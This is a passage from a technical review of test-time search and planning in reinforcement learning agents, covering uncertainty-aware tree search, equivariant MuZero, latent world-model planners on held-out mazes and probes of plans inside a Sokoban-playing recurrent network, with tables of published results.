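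### Uncertainty in search with a learned model

*Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different kind of uncertainty in tree search, which comes from chance in the environment and would remain no matter how much data a network was trained on. In the paper's example, one action always returns 5 and another returns 10 or 0 with equal probability. The means are equal, but a cautious planner should prefer the first. The paper's two algorithms store a distribution of returns for each action and compare the averages of the worst outcomes, which reduced catastrophic results on planning tasks with random events. The experiments don't test value networks on new levels.

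Oren, Spaan and colleagues (2022), in *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search*, come closer to MuZero's problem. They attach an uncertainty to each predicted reward and to the value at the leaf, and pass both up the tree. If these errors are independent, a simulated path of $n$ steps has a return with variance

$$\sum_{j=0}^{n-1}\gamma^{2j}\,\mathrm{Var}[r_j] + \gamma^{2n}\,\mathrm{Var}[v_n]$$

Errors from different simulations may be correlated, as described earlier for MuZero's learned model. Oren and colleagues therefore average the simulations' standard deviations, which gives an upper bound on the standard deviation of the average value even if the errors are perfectly correlated.

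The search then adds $\beta$ times this uncertainty to each action's mean value. A positive $\beta$ draws the agent toward unfamiliar actions, and Oren and colleagues use it during training to find rare rewards. One of their tasks is Deep Sea, a grid where only one sequence of moves reaches the goal. AlphaZero with its usual exploration almost never solved it. With the new search, both AlphaZero and MuZero solved it, with less experience than an equivalent agent that did not carry uncertainty through the tree.

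Oren and colleagues don't use the bonus when they evaluate the trained agent, and search by mean value as usual. They propose a negative $\beta$ to reduce overestimation but don't test it. Their tasks, Deep Sea and writing short programs in a one-instruction language, have no held-out levels.

Using the method on new levels would also require a suitable measure of uncertainty. In Deep Sea, Oren and colleagues use visit counts and random network distillation, which measures how unfamiliar a state is. In a new maze, every state may look unfamiliar. Such a signal would be of little use because, as *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) explains, examining an uncertain leaf is worthwhile only if the result could change the choice at the root. If every corridor has the same high uncertainty, the search has no basis for choosing which one to check. Even an exact measure of the size of the network's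 errors would not solve this problem at the maze fork described earlier, since the network is wrong by about 0.6 in both corridors.

A search with a learned model also needs an uncertainty estimate for the model's hidden states, and that uncertainty should grow as the search moves further from the real state. Oren and colleagues propose a way to handle this growth, but their MuZero agent explored successfully without it. No published experiment appears to have tested uncertainty-aware tree search with a learned model on held-out levels, where the model and the value function would both be unreliable.

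## Architectures built to carry planning over to new levels

The Bayesian planners kept the value network and changed how the search used it. Other researchers have tried to reduce errors on new levels by changing the networks themselves. One group built a MuZero agent that treats a maze and its rotated versions alike, and another built a planner that attends to only a few objects at a time. A third approach drops the explicit model and lets a recurrent network learn its own way of planning.

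### Rotated mazes

Suppose an agent has learned to go down at a certain junction. If the maze turns 90 degrees clockwise, the right move at the same junction is left. An ordinary network has no built-in reason to connect the two cases. A function $f$ is equivariant to rotation if rotating its input rotates its output to match:

$$f(Rx) = R\,f(x)$$

Here $R$ is a 90-degree turn. For a policy, $R$ on the right-hand side replaces "down" with "left", and so on. Rewards and values have no direction, so they should stay the same when the maze turns.

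Deac and colleagues build this property into MuZero by running one encoder network $h$ on all four orientations of a maze $X$:

$$z = \left(h(X),\; h(RX),\; h(R^2X),\; h(R^3X)\right)$$

If the maze is rotated, the encoder produces the same four blocks in a different order, starting with $h(RX)$ and ending with $h(X)$. The dynamics function treats each block the same way, which preserves the order. The reward and value functions add the blocks, so the order doesn't affect them. The policy prior averages four action distributions after translating each one back to the maze's actual orientation.

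MuZero chooses actions through search rather than directly from these outputs, so Deac and colleagues also had to prove that the search respects rotation. Before the first simulation, all visit counts and mean values are zero in both the original maze and the rotated one. Suppose the two trees match after some number of simulations, so that corresponding actions have the same counts and values. Their pUCT scores then match too, so the next simulation takes the corresponding path, reaches the corresponding node and returns the same value. The trees therefore still match, and by induction they do so until the budget runs out. The search has to break ties at random, because a fixed rule such as "prefer up" would treat the two mazes differently.

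The proof guarantees that the agent plays the same way in a rotated maze as in the original, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent plays well. An agent that walks into a dead end in the original maze will walk into the same dead end in the rotated one, at any search budget. The equal scores on original and rotated Minipacman maps therefore follow from the design and are not evidence that search corrected errors.

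The better scores on entirely different maps are more informative, since the proof does not cover them. They probably improved because the encoder processes every training map in four orientations, so five maps provide some of the variety of 20. Training an ordinary MuZero on rotated copies might have much of the same effect, but Deac and colleagues did not test such an agent.

Deac and colleagues also trained agents on 500 mazes from Procgen's Chaser and tested them on the same mazes, rotated mazes and different mazes. Chaser has a more complex set of actions, so they kept an ordinary policy network, and the full guarantee no longer applies. In Minipacman, the same substitution had made no significant difference. The partly equivariant agent consistently outperformed the others in Chaser. The paper reports the scores for both games only as charts. As in Minipacman, they never switched the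 search off, so the Chaser results don't show how much search contributes.

Rotation is also a narrow kind of novelty. Rotating a maze preserves its junctions and corridor lengths, while a new Procgen seed changes the layout and the artwork. The designer has to know the symmetry in advance, and many games don't have it. Turning the levels of a platform game such as Jumper sideways would break it, because gravity would pull the player in the wrong direction.

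### Planning over a few objects

Zhao and colleagues designed their lava-grid agent to ignore most of the grid when it predicts the result of an action. Whether a step forward is safe depends on the cell ahead, not on lava in a distant corner. A model that always processes the whole grid can learn accidental correlations between distant lava and the safety of a step, which then fail in a new layout.

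The agent represents an 8×8 grid as a set of 64 objects, one per cell, each with its features and position. For each action in the search, an attention mechanism scores the objects for relevance and keeps only the top few (eight in the main version). The model predicts how the selected objects will change, what reward will follow and whether the episode will end. A second attention step then copies the changes back into the full set. This bottleneck applies only to the model, and the value function still takes all 64 objects as input.

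Zhao and colleagues trained the agents for 2.5 million steps on the lava grids described earlier and tested them on the turned grids at four difficulties, with lava probabilities from 0.25 to 0.55. They ran each agent 20 times and published most success rates as charts.

| Agent | Use of the model | Training distribution | Turned grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck planner | search before each action | near the optimum | best at all four difficulties |
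| Planner without a bottleneck | search before each action | no significant difference from the bottleneck planner | clearly worse than the bottleneck planner |
| Model-free agent | none | no significant difference from the bottleneck planner | worse than the bottleneck planner |
| Background planner, true model | training only | learns quickly | no significant gain over the model-free agent |

The first three agents did equally well on the training distribution, so the differences in their scores on the turned grids reflect how well they transfer. The set of objects also mattered. An agent that compressed the grid into a single vector learned one fixed grid well but did very badly when every episode had a new one, which suggests that it relied on memorizing the grid.

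The lead over the model-free agent could still come from planning during training, planning at test time or both. To separate the two, Zhao and colleagues took agents trained with planning and switched it off on the turned grids, so that the agents acted on their value estimates alone. Mingde Zhao's doctoral thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), reports the comparison and concludes that planning at test time helps to close the generalization gap. With planning off, the agents still outperformed the model-free agent, which Zhao attributes to better value estimates and representations from planning during training. The results are learning curves, so they show the direction of the two effects but not their exact sizes.

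This experiment tests the same trained agent on unseen levels with and without search over a learned model, a comparison that the Procgen study of MuZero lacked. In both cases the agent takes its highest-valued action, apart from one random action in every 1,000, so the rule for choosing actions can't explain the difference in results.

How much test-time search helps depends on the search rule. On the turned grids, the planner switched from the value-guided rule used in training to the random expansion described earlier. Test-time search would have looked less useful under the original rule.

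Further measurements suggest why search helped. On the turned grids, the model's prediction errors along the chosen search paths fell throughout training, while the value function guided the search badly. The model-free agent chose the best actions on the training distribution, but the bottleneck planner with random expansion was the only agent tested whose actions did not get significantly worse on the turned grids. This fits the earlier analysis, in which lookahead helps when errors in the value function outweigh errors in the model.

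However, the search had a budget of only five model steps, and crossing the grid takes at least seven forward moves, so the search could not reach the goal from the starting edge. Much of the benefit probably came from avoiding lava. A predicted death ends a branch with no reward, which replaces an inflated value estimate with zero. In an ordinary maze, a wrong turn has no immediate penalty, so five steps of search could help much less.

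A search budget of five also worked best among those Zhao and colleagues tried at a lava probability of 0.35. They used each budget for both training and testing, so the result does not show whether lengthening the search only at test time would help or hurt.

The planner with the bottleneck kept its advantage in other versions of the task. On grids from 6×6 to 10×10, its performance fell more slowly with size than that of the planner without a bottleneck. It also did better when the agent had to fetch a key before opening a chest.

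### Imagined targets that the agent can't reach

Zhao's thesis introduces Skipper, an agent that plans over longer distances by searching over checkpoints instead of single actions. A generative model produces the checkpoints, which are states the agent might pass through. For each pair of checkpoints, a network estimates the reward collected on the way and the discount, which is smaller for longer trips. The agent finds the best route through this graph, and a second policy carries out each leg. In one experiment, Skipper trained on only 50 grids. In most tests on new grids, it did significantly better than the other methods, including existing planners that set their own subgoals.

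The thesis also proves how errors in the graph affect the value of a plan. If each reward estimate is off by at most a fraction $\epsilon_v$ of the range of values $V$, and each discount estimate by at most $\epsilon_\gamma$, the error in the plan's value is roughly at most

$$\frac{\epsilon_v V}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\epsilon_\gamma V}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $V = 1$, errors of 0.001 in the reward estimates can shift the plan's value by 0.01, and errors of the same size in the discounts can shift it by 0.1. An imagined checkpoint that the agent can never reach has a true discount of zero. If the network assigns it 0.5, the error is far larger than the bound allows, and the planner may choose a route that the agent cannot follow.

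Zhao found that most agents that generate their own targets accept them without checking whether they are feasible, and can behave erratically while pursuing impossible ones. Some of these targets are permanently out of reach, and others only temporarily. Zhao proposed a separate network that learns to estimate whether a target is feasible, so that the planner can reject infeasible ones. This network significantly improved several kinds of planning agents in tests that covered both decision-time and background planning.

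MuZero avoids this exact problem because it extends its search one action at a time and doesn't propose distant targets. Its model can still predict impossible positions, as the decoded Gomoku boards showed. A feasibility check might catch a predicted step through a wall, but on an unseen level the checking network would also be given unfamiliar input.

### Extra thinking time in Sokoban

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) tested whether an agent can learn to plan without an explicit model. Its Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC) network keeps a memory for every square of the board. In the main version, three recurrent layers update this memory three times before each action. Each update, or tick, passes information between neighboring squares. The network learns by ordinary model-free training, and its loss has no term for predicting the next state.

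They trained it on 900,000 Sokoban levels with four boxes and tested it on levels outside that set. The table shows the results after a billion steps.

| Agent | Unseen levels solved |
|---|---|
| DRC | 99% |
| ResNet, a deep feedforward network | 96% |
| Smaller convolutional network | 92% |
| I2A, which imagines futures with a learned model | 84% |
| LSTM, a recurrent network without a spatial memory | 74% |
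| ATreeC, a network structured like a tree search | 57% |
| Value iteration network | 56% |

The original I2A paper had reported 90%, under somewhat different training conditions. When the number of boxes increased to seven, DRC's success rate fell by 3.5%, compared with a reported 34% for I2A.

When Guez and colleagues cut the training set to 10,000 levels, the DRC network solved 6.5% fewer test levels than training levels. For a version with one layer and one tick, the gap was 33.5%. The larger network has more parameters and also does more computation per move, so the comparison does not separate their effects.

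A thinking step gives the trained network more computation without changing its weights. During each step, the network sees the opening position again and cannot move, but its memory keeps updating. Guez and colleagues gave DRC up to ten such steps on medium-difficulty levels, which a weaker network had failed to solve in ten attempts. The extra steps raised the share of levels DRC solved by about 5% but did not improve the performance of a plain LSTM.

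The board is fully visible from the start, so the thinking steps provide no new information about the level. The gain has to come from extra computation at test time, which makes adding thinking steps closely comparable to raising MuZero's search budget. As with MuZero, more computation doesn't always help. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC agent and found that six thinking steps gave a gain of 4.7%, but performance declined slightly beyond 16.

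The extra thinking time mainly prevents hasty moves. In levels that the agent solved with six thinking steps but failed without any, it put the first box on a target about four moves too early when it had no thinking steps, which can block the other boxes.

The agent also gains thinking time on its own by walking in circles at the start of a level, although every move slightly reduces its reward. Six forced thinking steps removed about 75% of these early detours. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced a detour with the same number of thinking steps, the agent usually continued along the same path. Even the run without forced thinking steps therefore includes some extra thinking, so the 4.7% probably understates its total value.

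Taufeeque and colleagues adapted the network to larger boards and tested it on simple but long zigzag levels. The network solved levels up to 15×15 but failed at 16×16 and above, no matter how many thinking steps it had.

### Finding the plan inside the network

An agent can benefit from extra computation without forming a plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in a DRC agent's memory. They define planning as forming possible sequences of future actions, evaluating their consequences and letting the result influence what the agent does.

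They first trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take the network's internal activity as input. For each square, one probe predicts whether the agent will step there again and from which direction. Another predicts whether the agent will push a box off the square and in which direction. The probes did far better with the network's memory as input than with the raw board, so the memory contains information about future moves that isn't easy to extract from the board.

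Bush and colleagues then gave the agent five thinking steps, or 15 extra ticks, in 1,000 episodes. The decoded plans became steadily better predictions of the agent's eventual actions. In individual levels, the plan grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Sometimes the agent dropped a blocked route and formed another.

A probe can also detect information that the network never uses, so they edited the plans directly. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent to walk, and 200 with a short and a long route for it to push a box along. They added the probe's signal for "never" along the short route and a direction signal at the start of the long one. An edit counted as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

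| Edited route | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Random signals, range over layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% | 27.8–33.7% |
| Box's path | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% | 4.1–31.5% |

The stored plans therefore influence what the agent does. Bush and colleagues also compared saved versions of the network from the first 50 million steps of training. Versions with more readable plans solved more additional levels when given time to think. This correlation is weaker evidence, because the readability of the plans and the benefit of thinking time could both improve with training for separate reasons.

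Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced the plan to specific parts of the network. They found 59 channels in its memory that mark the future paths of the agent and the boxes. Erasing what these channels carried over from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6%. Doing this to a random 37 of the path channels cut it by 41.3%, while doing it to 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%.

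The weights connecting the path channels extend a route one square at a time. Walls and other obstacles produce negative signals, which travel back along a failed route and erase it. The network has learned part of a model of how moves change positions, although its training objective did not explicitly require one.

It is less clear whether this counts as search. In the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network assigns a value to each of several plans and picks the best, though they had low confidence in that conclusion. In the 2025 study, two equally good routes were active at once until the one with slightly stronger activation suppressed the other. The network therefore compares routes, but not through tree search like MuZero's.

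### What remains when search is switched off

In Hamrick and colleagues' experiment, MuZero's prior solved 85% of Sokoban puzzles without test-time search. The prior might do some planning of its own rather than rely only on learned reflexes. The DRC results show that a network can form and revise a plan before it outputs an action. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a DRC agent that plays Mini PacMan and in a Sokoban agent with a ResNet, the style of network used in Hamrick and colleagues' MuZero.

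If MuZero's network does some planning of its own, the 9.7 points that MuZero lost without test-time search measure what tree search added to that planning, not the value of all planning at test time. Training could encourage the network to plan, since the prior has to reproduce the results of a search in a single pass. Model-free comparison agents may also plan without a search tree, so the same caution applies to them.

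None of these studies examined MuZero's own networks, and not every network learns to plan. The plain LSTM gained nothing from thinking time, and Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Probes could test directly whether MuZero's prior already encodes the route through an unseen maze before the search begins. If it does, the search would have little to add.

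Explicit search also remains useful for networks that plan internally. Guez and colleagues trained a larger DRC network with nine layers, which solved 80% of 3,332 hard levels in under 48 minutes, or less than one second per level. A tree search guided by the smaller and much weaker one-layer version solved 94%, but took ten hours, or about 11 seconds per level.

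## Held-out mazes where planning is the whole policy

MuZero's prior and the DRC network can both choose a move without a tree search. Since 2025, several groups have tested maze agents that have no policy network and must find every action by trying out sequences in a learned model. If such an agent reaches its goal in an unseen maze, test-time search found the route.

### A planner without a policy

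*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced PLDM ("planning with a latent dynamics model"), which learns from recorded movement that contains observations and actions but no rewards. An encoder $h$ turns an observation into a latent, or hidden, state, and a predictor $f$ predicts the state that follows an action. Training pulls each predicted state toward the encoding of the actual next observation. MuZero's loss does not include this comparison. The networks could satisfy this objective by giving every observation the same encoding, so further loss terms force the latent states to vary.

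At test time, the agent receives an image of the goal and encodes it as $z_g$. It then looks for the sequence of $H$ actions with the lowest cost:

$$\text{cost}(a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \lVert z_g - \hat z_t \rVert, \qquad \hat z_t = f(\hat z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

The search method, MPPI, adds random noise to the current plan to make hundreds of variants. It unrolls the model along each variant, then averages the variants, giving far more weight to those with low costs. In the mazes, the agent carries out four actions, then plans again.

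The search uses distance to the goal in place of a value function, and this distance can mislead it in a similar way. Suppose the distance counts cells and ignores walls, and the agent picks the plan with the lowest total distance. The goal is two cells away, behind a wall, and the way around takes six steps at distances of 3, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. Over six steps, the total is 13 for the detour and 12 for standing still, so the agent stays put. Over seven steps, standing still totals 14 and the detour still totals 13, so the agent sets off. Without a policy prior or a learned value function, the search has to plan beyond the end of the detour to choose it.

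PLDM can't choose actions without search, so experimenters can't isolate the effect of test-time search by turning it off, as they can with MuZero. They can instead change how much the agent searches, how it scores a sequence of actions or which model it uses, or they can compare it with policies trained on the same data.

### Five training layouts

Sobal and colleagues trained PLDM and five policy-learning methods to reach goals, using the same recordings of random actions and no rewards. The agent was a ball with momentum, seen from above, in mazes of 4×4 cells, 50% to 75% of which were open. Each training set held a million steps spread over 5, 10, 20 or 40 layouts. The test used 40 other layouts, with goals at least three cells away.

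PLDM did best on the new layouts and could solve them after training on only five layouts, while the policies failed. In a second test, Sobal and colleagues sorted new layouts by how many cells differed from the nearest training layout. As the number of differing cells grew, every method except PLDM got worse. Sobal and colleagues published these success rates as curves averaged over three seeds, and each group in the second test had only 25 trials.

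When all six methods trained and played on a single fixed maze, PLDM solved 99% of the tasks and the policies solved between 97% and 100%. The policies could therefore learn to navigate a maze, and they failed on the held-out mazes because the layout changed.

PLDM did worse than the five policies in a different environment, two rooms joined by a door that never moves. After training on plentiful, good recordings, it reached 79.6% of its goals, while the policies reached between 86% and 100%.

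### Larger mazes and farther goals

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) extends the test to Diverse Maze, a set of mazes with 8×8 cells inside the outer wall. The training data contain 2,000 episodes of random actions in each of 25 layouts, and the test uses 20 held-out layouts.

The paper also introduces a hierarchical planner with a second model that predicts ten steps at a time. This model takes as input a macro-action, a code of eight numbers that summarizes the ten actions. The agent first searches over macro-actions for a coarse route to the goal. It then takes the first predicted state on this route as a subgoal and searches over ordinary actions to reach it.

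The table shows success on the held-out layouts by the length of the shortest path to the goal. GCIQL trains a policy from a value function learned for many goals. HIQL is similar but has two policies, one to propose subgoals and one to reach them. HILP learns a latent space in which distance reflects the number of steps between states, along with a policy that can move in any direction in that space.

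| Method | Plans at test time | 5–8 cells | 9–12 cells | 13–16 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCIQL | no | 85% | 40% | 33% |
| HIQL | no | 88% | 73% | 48% |
| HILP | no | 48% | 20% | 10% |
| PLDM, flat | yes | 100% | 84% | 44% |
| PLDM, hierarchical | yes | 100% | 95% | 83% |

Subgoals help policies as well as planners, so it is fairest to compare flat methods with each other and hierarchical methods with each other. Flat PLDM beats GCIQL by 15, 44 and 11 points. Hierarchical PLDM's lead over HIQL grows with distance, from 12 to 22 to 35 points.

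Flat PLDM scores 44% on the farthest goals, slightly below HIQL, although the paper describes both planners as better than the policies. The same paper's comparison of model sizes lists flat PLDM at 63% for these goals. With that figure, flat PLDM would beat HIQL, and the benefit of the hierarchy would shrink from 39 points to 20.

To reach distant goals, the flat planner has to predict up to 250 steps ahead with a model trained to predict 14, and errors accumulate with depth, as in the earlier bound on lookahead. It also has to choose 500 numbers, two for each step. The hierarchical planner needs fewer predictions to cover the same distance and searches a more compact space. When the paper replaced each macro-action with the 20 raw numbers it summarizes, success fell from 95% to 52% at medium distance and from 83% to 37% at the farthest. Both results are below the flat planner's, so predicting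 more steps at a time isn't enough if the search becomes harder.

More computation did not make up for the flat planner's lack of a hierarchy. Its search ranged from 70 to 4,000 sequences and from 100 to 275 steps, but at medium distance the hierarchical planner did better with a third or a quarter of the computing time (both figures appear in the paper). A larger flat model, with about as many parameters as the hierarchical one, didn't help either, scoring 82% and 59% on the two harder sets of goals.

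### Why this is the strongest case, and what else differs

PLDM provides the strongest evidence for test-time search on unseen levels. It solves new mazes by planning with a learned model, in experiments where trained policies often fail. On a familiar maze, PLDM and the policies do equally well, so its advantage appears when an agent needs to generalize. PLDM does this without a strong value function or prior, although Hamrick and colleagues argued that search is ineffective in difficult environments without one.

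It also supports the earlier suggestion that a model of how moves work transfers to a new maze more easily than knowledge of which moves are best.

Planning is easier in this task than in Procgen's Maze for three reasons. The goal image gives the search a target at every step, whereas MuZero has to rely on its value function until a simulation reaches the cheese. The environment is deterministic. The recordings come from random actions, so they contain no rarely tried actions of the kind that MuZero's prior steers its search away from. The hierarchical planner also mildly restricts its own search by limiting each number in a macro-action to the range between the 2nd and 98th percentiles seen in training.

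The planners and the policies also differ in more than search:

- **Network design.** PLDM's latent state for the mazes is a map, and its predictor applies the same small filters everywhere on it. Apart from a normalization step, each prediction depends on a 7×7 patch of a 26×26 map. This builds in the assumption that walls work the same way everywhere. The policies came from existing code with its own encoders.
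- **Training signal.** PLDM learns what actions do. The policies learn which actions lead to a goal, usually one taken from the same recording. In the two-room environment, HILP coped well with short or aimless recordings, but the other four policies failed, probably because distant goals were then unlike anything in training. This can't be the whole explanation in the mazes, since the policies mastered a single one.
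- **Computation.** In the two-room environment, PLDM took 13.4 seconds per episode and GCIQL took 0.12.

Neither study includes a policy trained inside PLDM's own model and tested without search. Such a policy would share the planner's encoder and the information about walls that the model has learned. If it solved new mazes as well as the planner does, that success would be due to the model rather than to test-time search. Sobal and colleagues suggest training a policy on the planner's output, but only to save time.

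The number of training layouts matters for policies too. When trained on 25 layouts, GCIQL and HIQL reached at least 85% of the nearest goals in new mazes, so learning without test-time search can transfer over short distances.

### A learned distance to the goal

Destrade, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Guided Action Planning with JEPA World Models*, kept the search but changed the score. JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) is the general name for models like PLDM that predict latent states instead of images. The researchers trained the encoder so that the distance between two latent states approximates the number of steps needed to travel from one to the other, which makes the score a value function. In the wall example above, the distance would reflect the six steps of the detour instead of the two cells in between.

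The test followed the design of Sobal and colleagues, with five training layouts of 4×4 cells, different layouts for evaluation and 80 trials. The standard model solved 54% of the trials. The best of six value-based variants solved 63%, or about seven more trials, and was the only one to beat the standard model. It used a "quasi-distance", which can differ between the outward and return journeys. With an ordinary distance, the score was 49%.

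The value-based versions did better in a simpler environment with one wall and one door, where the best version raised success from 55% to 71% with small steps and from 89% to 96% with large ones. Destrade and colleagues suspect that the learned distances are accurate only between nearby states, because training rarely samples distant pairs and the signal from them is weak. In a new maze, the travel distance also depends on an arrangement of walls that the encoder has never seen. A value function could shorten a planner's search, but it brings back MuZero's generalization problem.

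### Replanning or one wide search

A planner of this kind can use its computation on one thorough search or on several small ones, each starting from a new observation. Zhang and Li (2026) compared the two in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, using the released models JEPA-WM and DINO-WM. The levels in their tests are not held out. PointMaze is a single U-shaped maze and Wall has a fixed layout, so only the starts and goals vary. The third task, Push-T, requires the agent to push a T-shaped block into position.

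The agent searched with the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples action sequences, keeps those with the best scores, samples again around their average and repeats. The small search used five rounds of 64 sequences, and the large one used 30 rounds of 300. The agent either made one plan for the whole episode or replanned six times. The table gives success rates over 144 episodes for JEPA-WM.

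| Task | Small search, one plan | Small search, replanning | Large search, one plan | Large search, replanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 61.8% | 89.6% | 77.1% | 91.0% |
| Push-T | 12.5% | 36.1% | 67.4% | 68.1% |
| Wall | 27.1% | 54.9% | 73.6% | 87.5% |

In PointMaze, replanning with small searches beat one large search, 89.6% to 77.1%, although it evaluated only 1,920 sequences per episode and the large search evaluated 9,000. In Push-T, the large search won, 67.4% to 36.1%. A single Push-T plan still beat replanning, 48.6% to 36.1%, when Zhang and Li gave it the same total of 1,920 sequences.

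A ranking test by Zhang and Li helps explain the difference. They ran the planner's final candidate sequences in the simulator and measured how far the sequence that the score ranked first fell short of the best one, on a scale where always picking the best gives 0 and picking at random gives 1. The shortfall was 0.61 in PointMaze and 0.58 in Push-T. When they scored the states that the sequences actually reached instead of the predicted ones, it fell to 0.06 in PointMaze but only to 0.53 in Push-T.

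PointMaze errors therefore come mostly from the model's predictions, which new observations can correct during the episode. In Push-T, the distance to the goal is a poor guide, and new observations don't improve it.

After a large search, choosing the final sequence by score made almost no difference. The top-ranked sequence in PointMaze succeeded in 75.7% of episodes, and a random one from the last round would have succeeded in 76.9%. With the small search, the figures were 56.2% and 34.0%. The score had already guided 29 rounds of selection toward good sequences, but ranking by score didn't identify the best of those that remained. In 82 of the 144 PointMaze episodes, some final candidates succeeded and others failed, and the top-ranked one did no better than chance.

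Zhang and Li also trained new scorers that ranked a fixed set of sequences more accurately, but planning success did not improve. In PointMaze, the original planner solved 33 of 48 episodes. When one of the new scorers chose among the planner's candidates, the agent solved 28.

### Correcting the model during the episode

Replanning starts from the agent's current position but uses the same model. If the model predicts that the agent can pass through a wall, the agent may walk into it, observe the maze again and make the same plan. A larger search would rely on the same false prediction.

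*AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent learn from its prediction errors during an episode. After each short run of actions, the agent compares the latent state it predicted with the encoding of what it observed. It takes one gradient step to reduce the error over its five most recent transitions, then replans with the updated model. Each episode starts from the original weights. The update needs no rewards, and on Push-T it added at most 0.03 seconds per plan.

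The maze test used 25 training layouts of 8×8 cells and five held-out ones, with goals three to five cells away. The table gives success rates over 150 episodes for two search methods, CEM and one that improves a plan by following the model's gradients.

| Parts of the model updated | Gradient search | CEM |
|---|---|---|
| None (frozen) | 53.3% | 49.3% |
| End of the predictor, end of the encoder | 66.0% | 55.3% |
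| Start of the predictor, end of the encoder | 78.7% | 70.7% |

The search settings were the same in every row, so the gains come from better predictions. In a maze the model had trained on, the same updates changed success by less than two points. The updates therefore seem to correct errors that arise in new layouts, although about a fifth of episodes still failed with the best version.

The second row shows the default method, and its six-point gain with CEM is no larger than the spread between test seeds. Wang and colleagues tried several choices of what to update, so the best row may somewhat overstate the benefit, especially with only five test layouts. They suggest that the start of the predictor matters most in new mazes because it is closest to the input state and action and can quickly adjust to which moves the walls now block.

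AdaJEPA adds information from the new maze, whereas more search computes further consequences of what the model already contains. AdaJEPA also changes the weights, so it is not zero-shot in the sense Kirk and colleagues use. Wang and colleagues did not try a much larger search with the frozen model, so it is unclear how many of its failures came from too small a search budget.

The frozen model's 53% is surprisingly low, since flat PLDM reached every goal at five to eight cells after training on the same number of layouts. However, AdaJEPA was limited to 20 plans per episode, while PLDM was allowed up to 125. PLDM also keeps a map as its latent state, whereas AdaJEPA compresses the image into a single vector. The model of Destrade and colleagues, which solved 54% of its mazes, uses a single vector too. Similarly, in Zhao and colleagues' lava grids, an agent with a single vector failed once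 the layouts changed. Part of PLDM's success on new mazes probably comes from its network design, though the studies differ in too many other ways to prove it.

### A learned rollout in place of search

In *Beyond Action Prediction*, Du, Du and colleagues (2026) kept the latent model and removed the search. Their method, HIJP, trains an inverse model to output an action given the current latent state and the goal. The predictor then estimates the next latent state, and the two steps repeat until there are five actions. The agent carries out all five, observes its new state and plans again.

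To isolate the effect of search, the researchers kept the trained networks but used the cross-entropy method (CEM) to choose actions instead. The table gives the average success rate over four goal distances, with 50 episodes at each.

| Task | Learned rollout | CEM search, same latent space |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher, a two-jointed arm | 81.5% | 75.5% |
| Push-T | 69.5% | 55.0% |
| OGCube, a robot arm moving a cube | 96.5% | 77.5% |
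| Mean | 82.5% | 69.3% |

There is little sign that joint training put the search at a disadvantage by shaping the latent space to suit the inverse model. LeWM, a similar model designed for CEM search, averages 69.8% on the same three tasks. The learned rollout was also 1.9 to 16.5 times faster than LeWM's planning.

The inverse model is a policy, since the first action in each rollout depends only on the real observation and the goal. The predictor only lets the agent commit to four more actions before it observes the environment again. The result therefore shows a policy beating test-time search on tasks the agent trained on, much as the policies matched or beat PLDM in the fixed maze and the two rooms.

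Du and colleagues varied the distance to the goal but did not test new layouts, where the policies in Diverse Maze fell behind. The source of the data may also matter. The recordings for Push-T and OGCube came from expert policies, so the inverse model could learn good actions by imitation, and it beat search by 14.5 and 19 points. On Reacher, where the recordings came from nearly random actions like those in Diverse Maze, the inverse model led by only 6 points.
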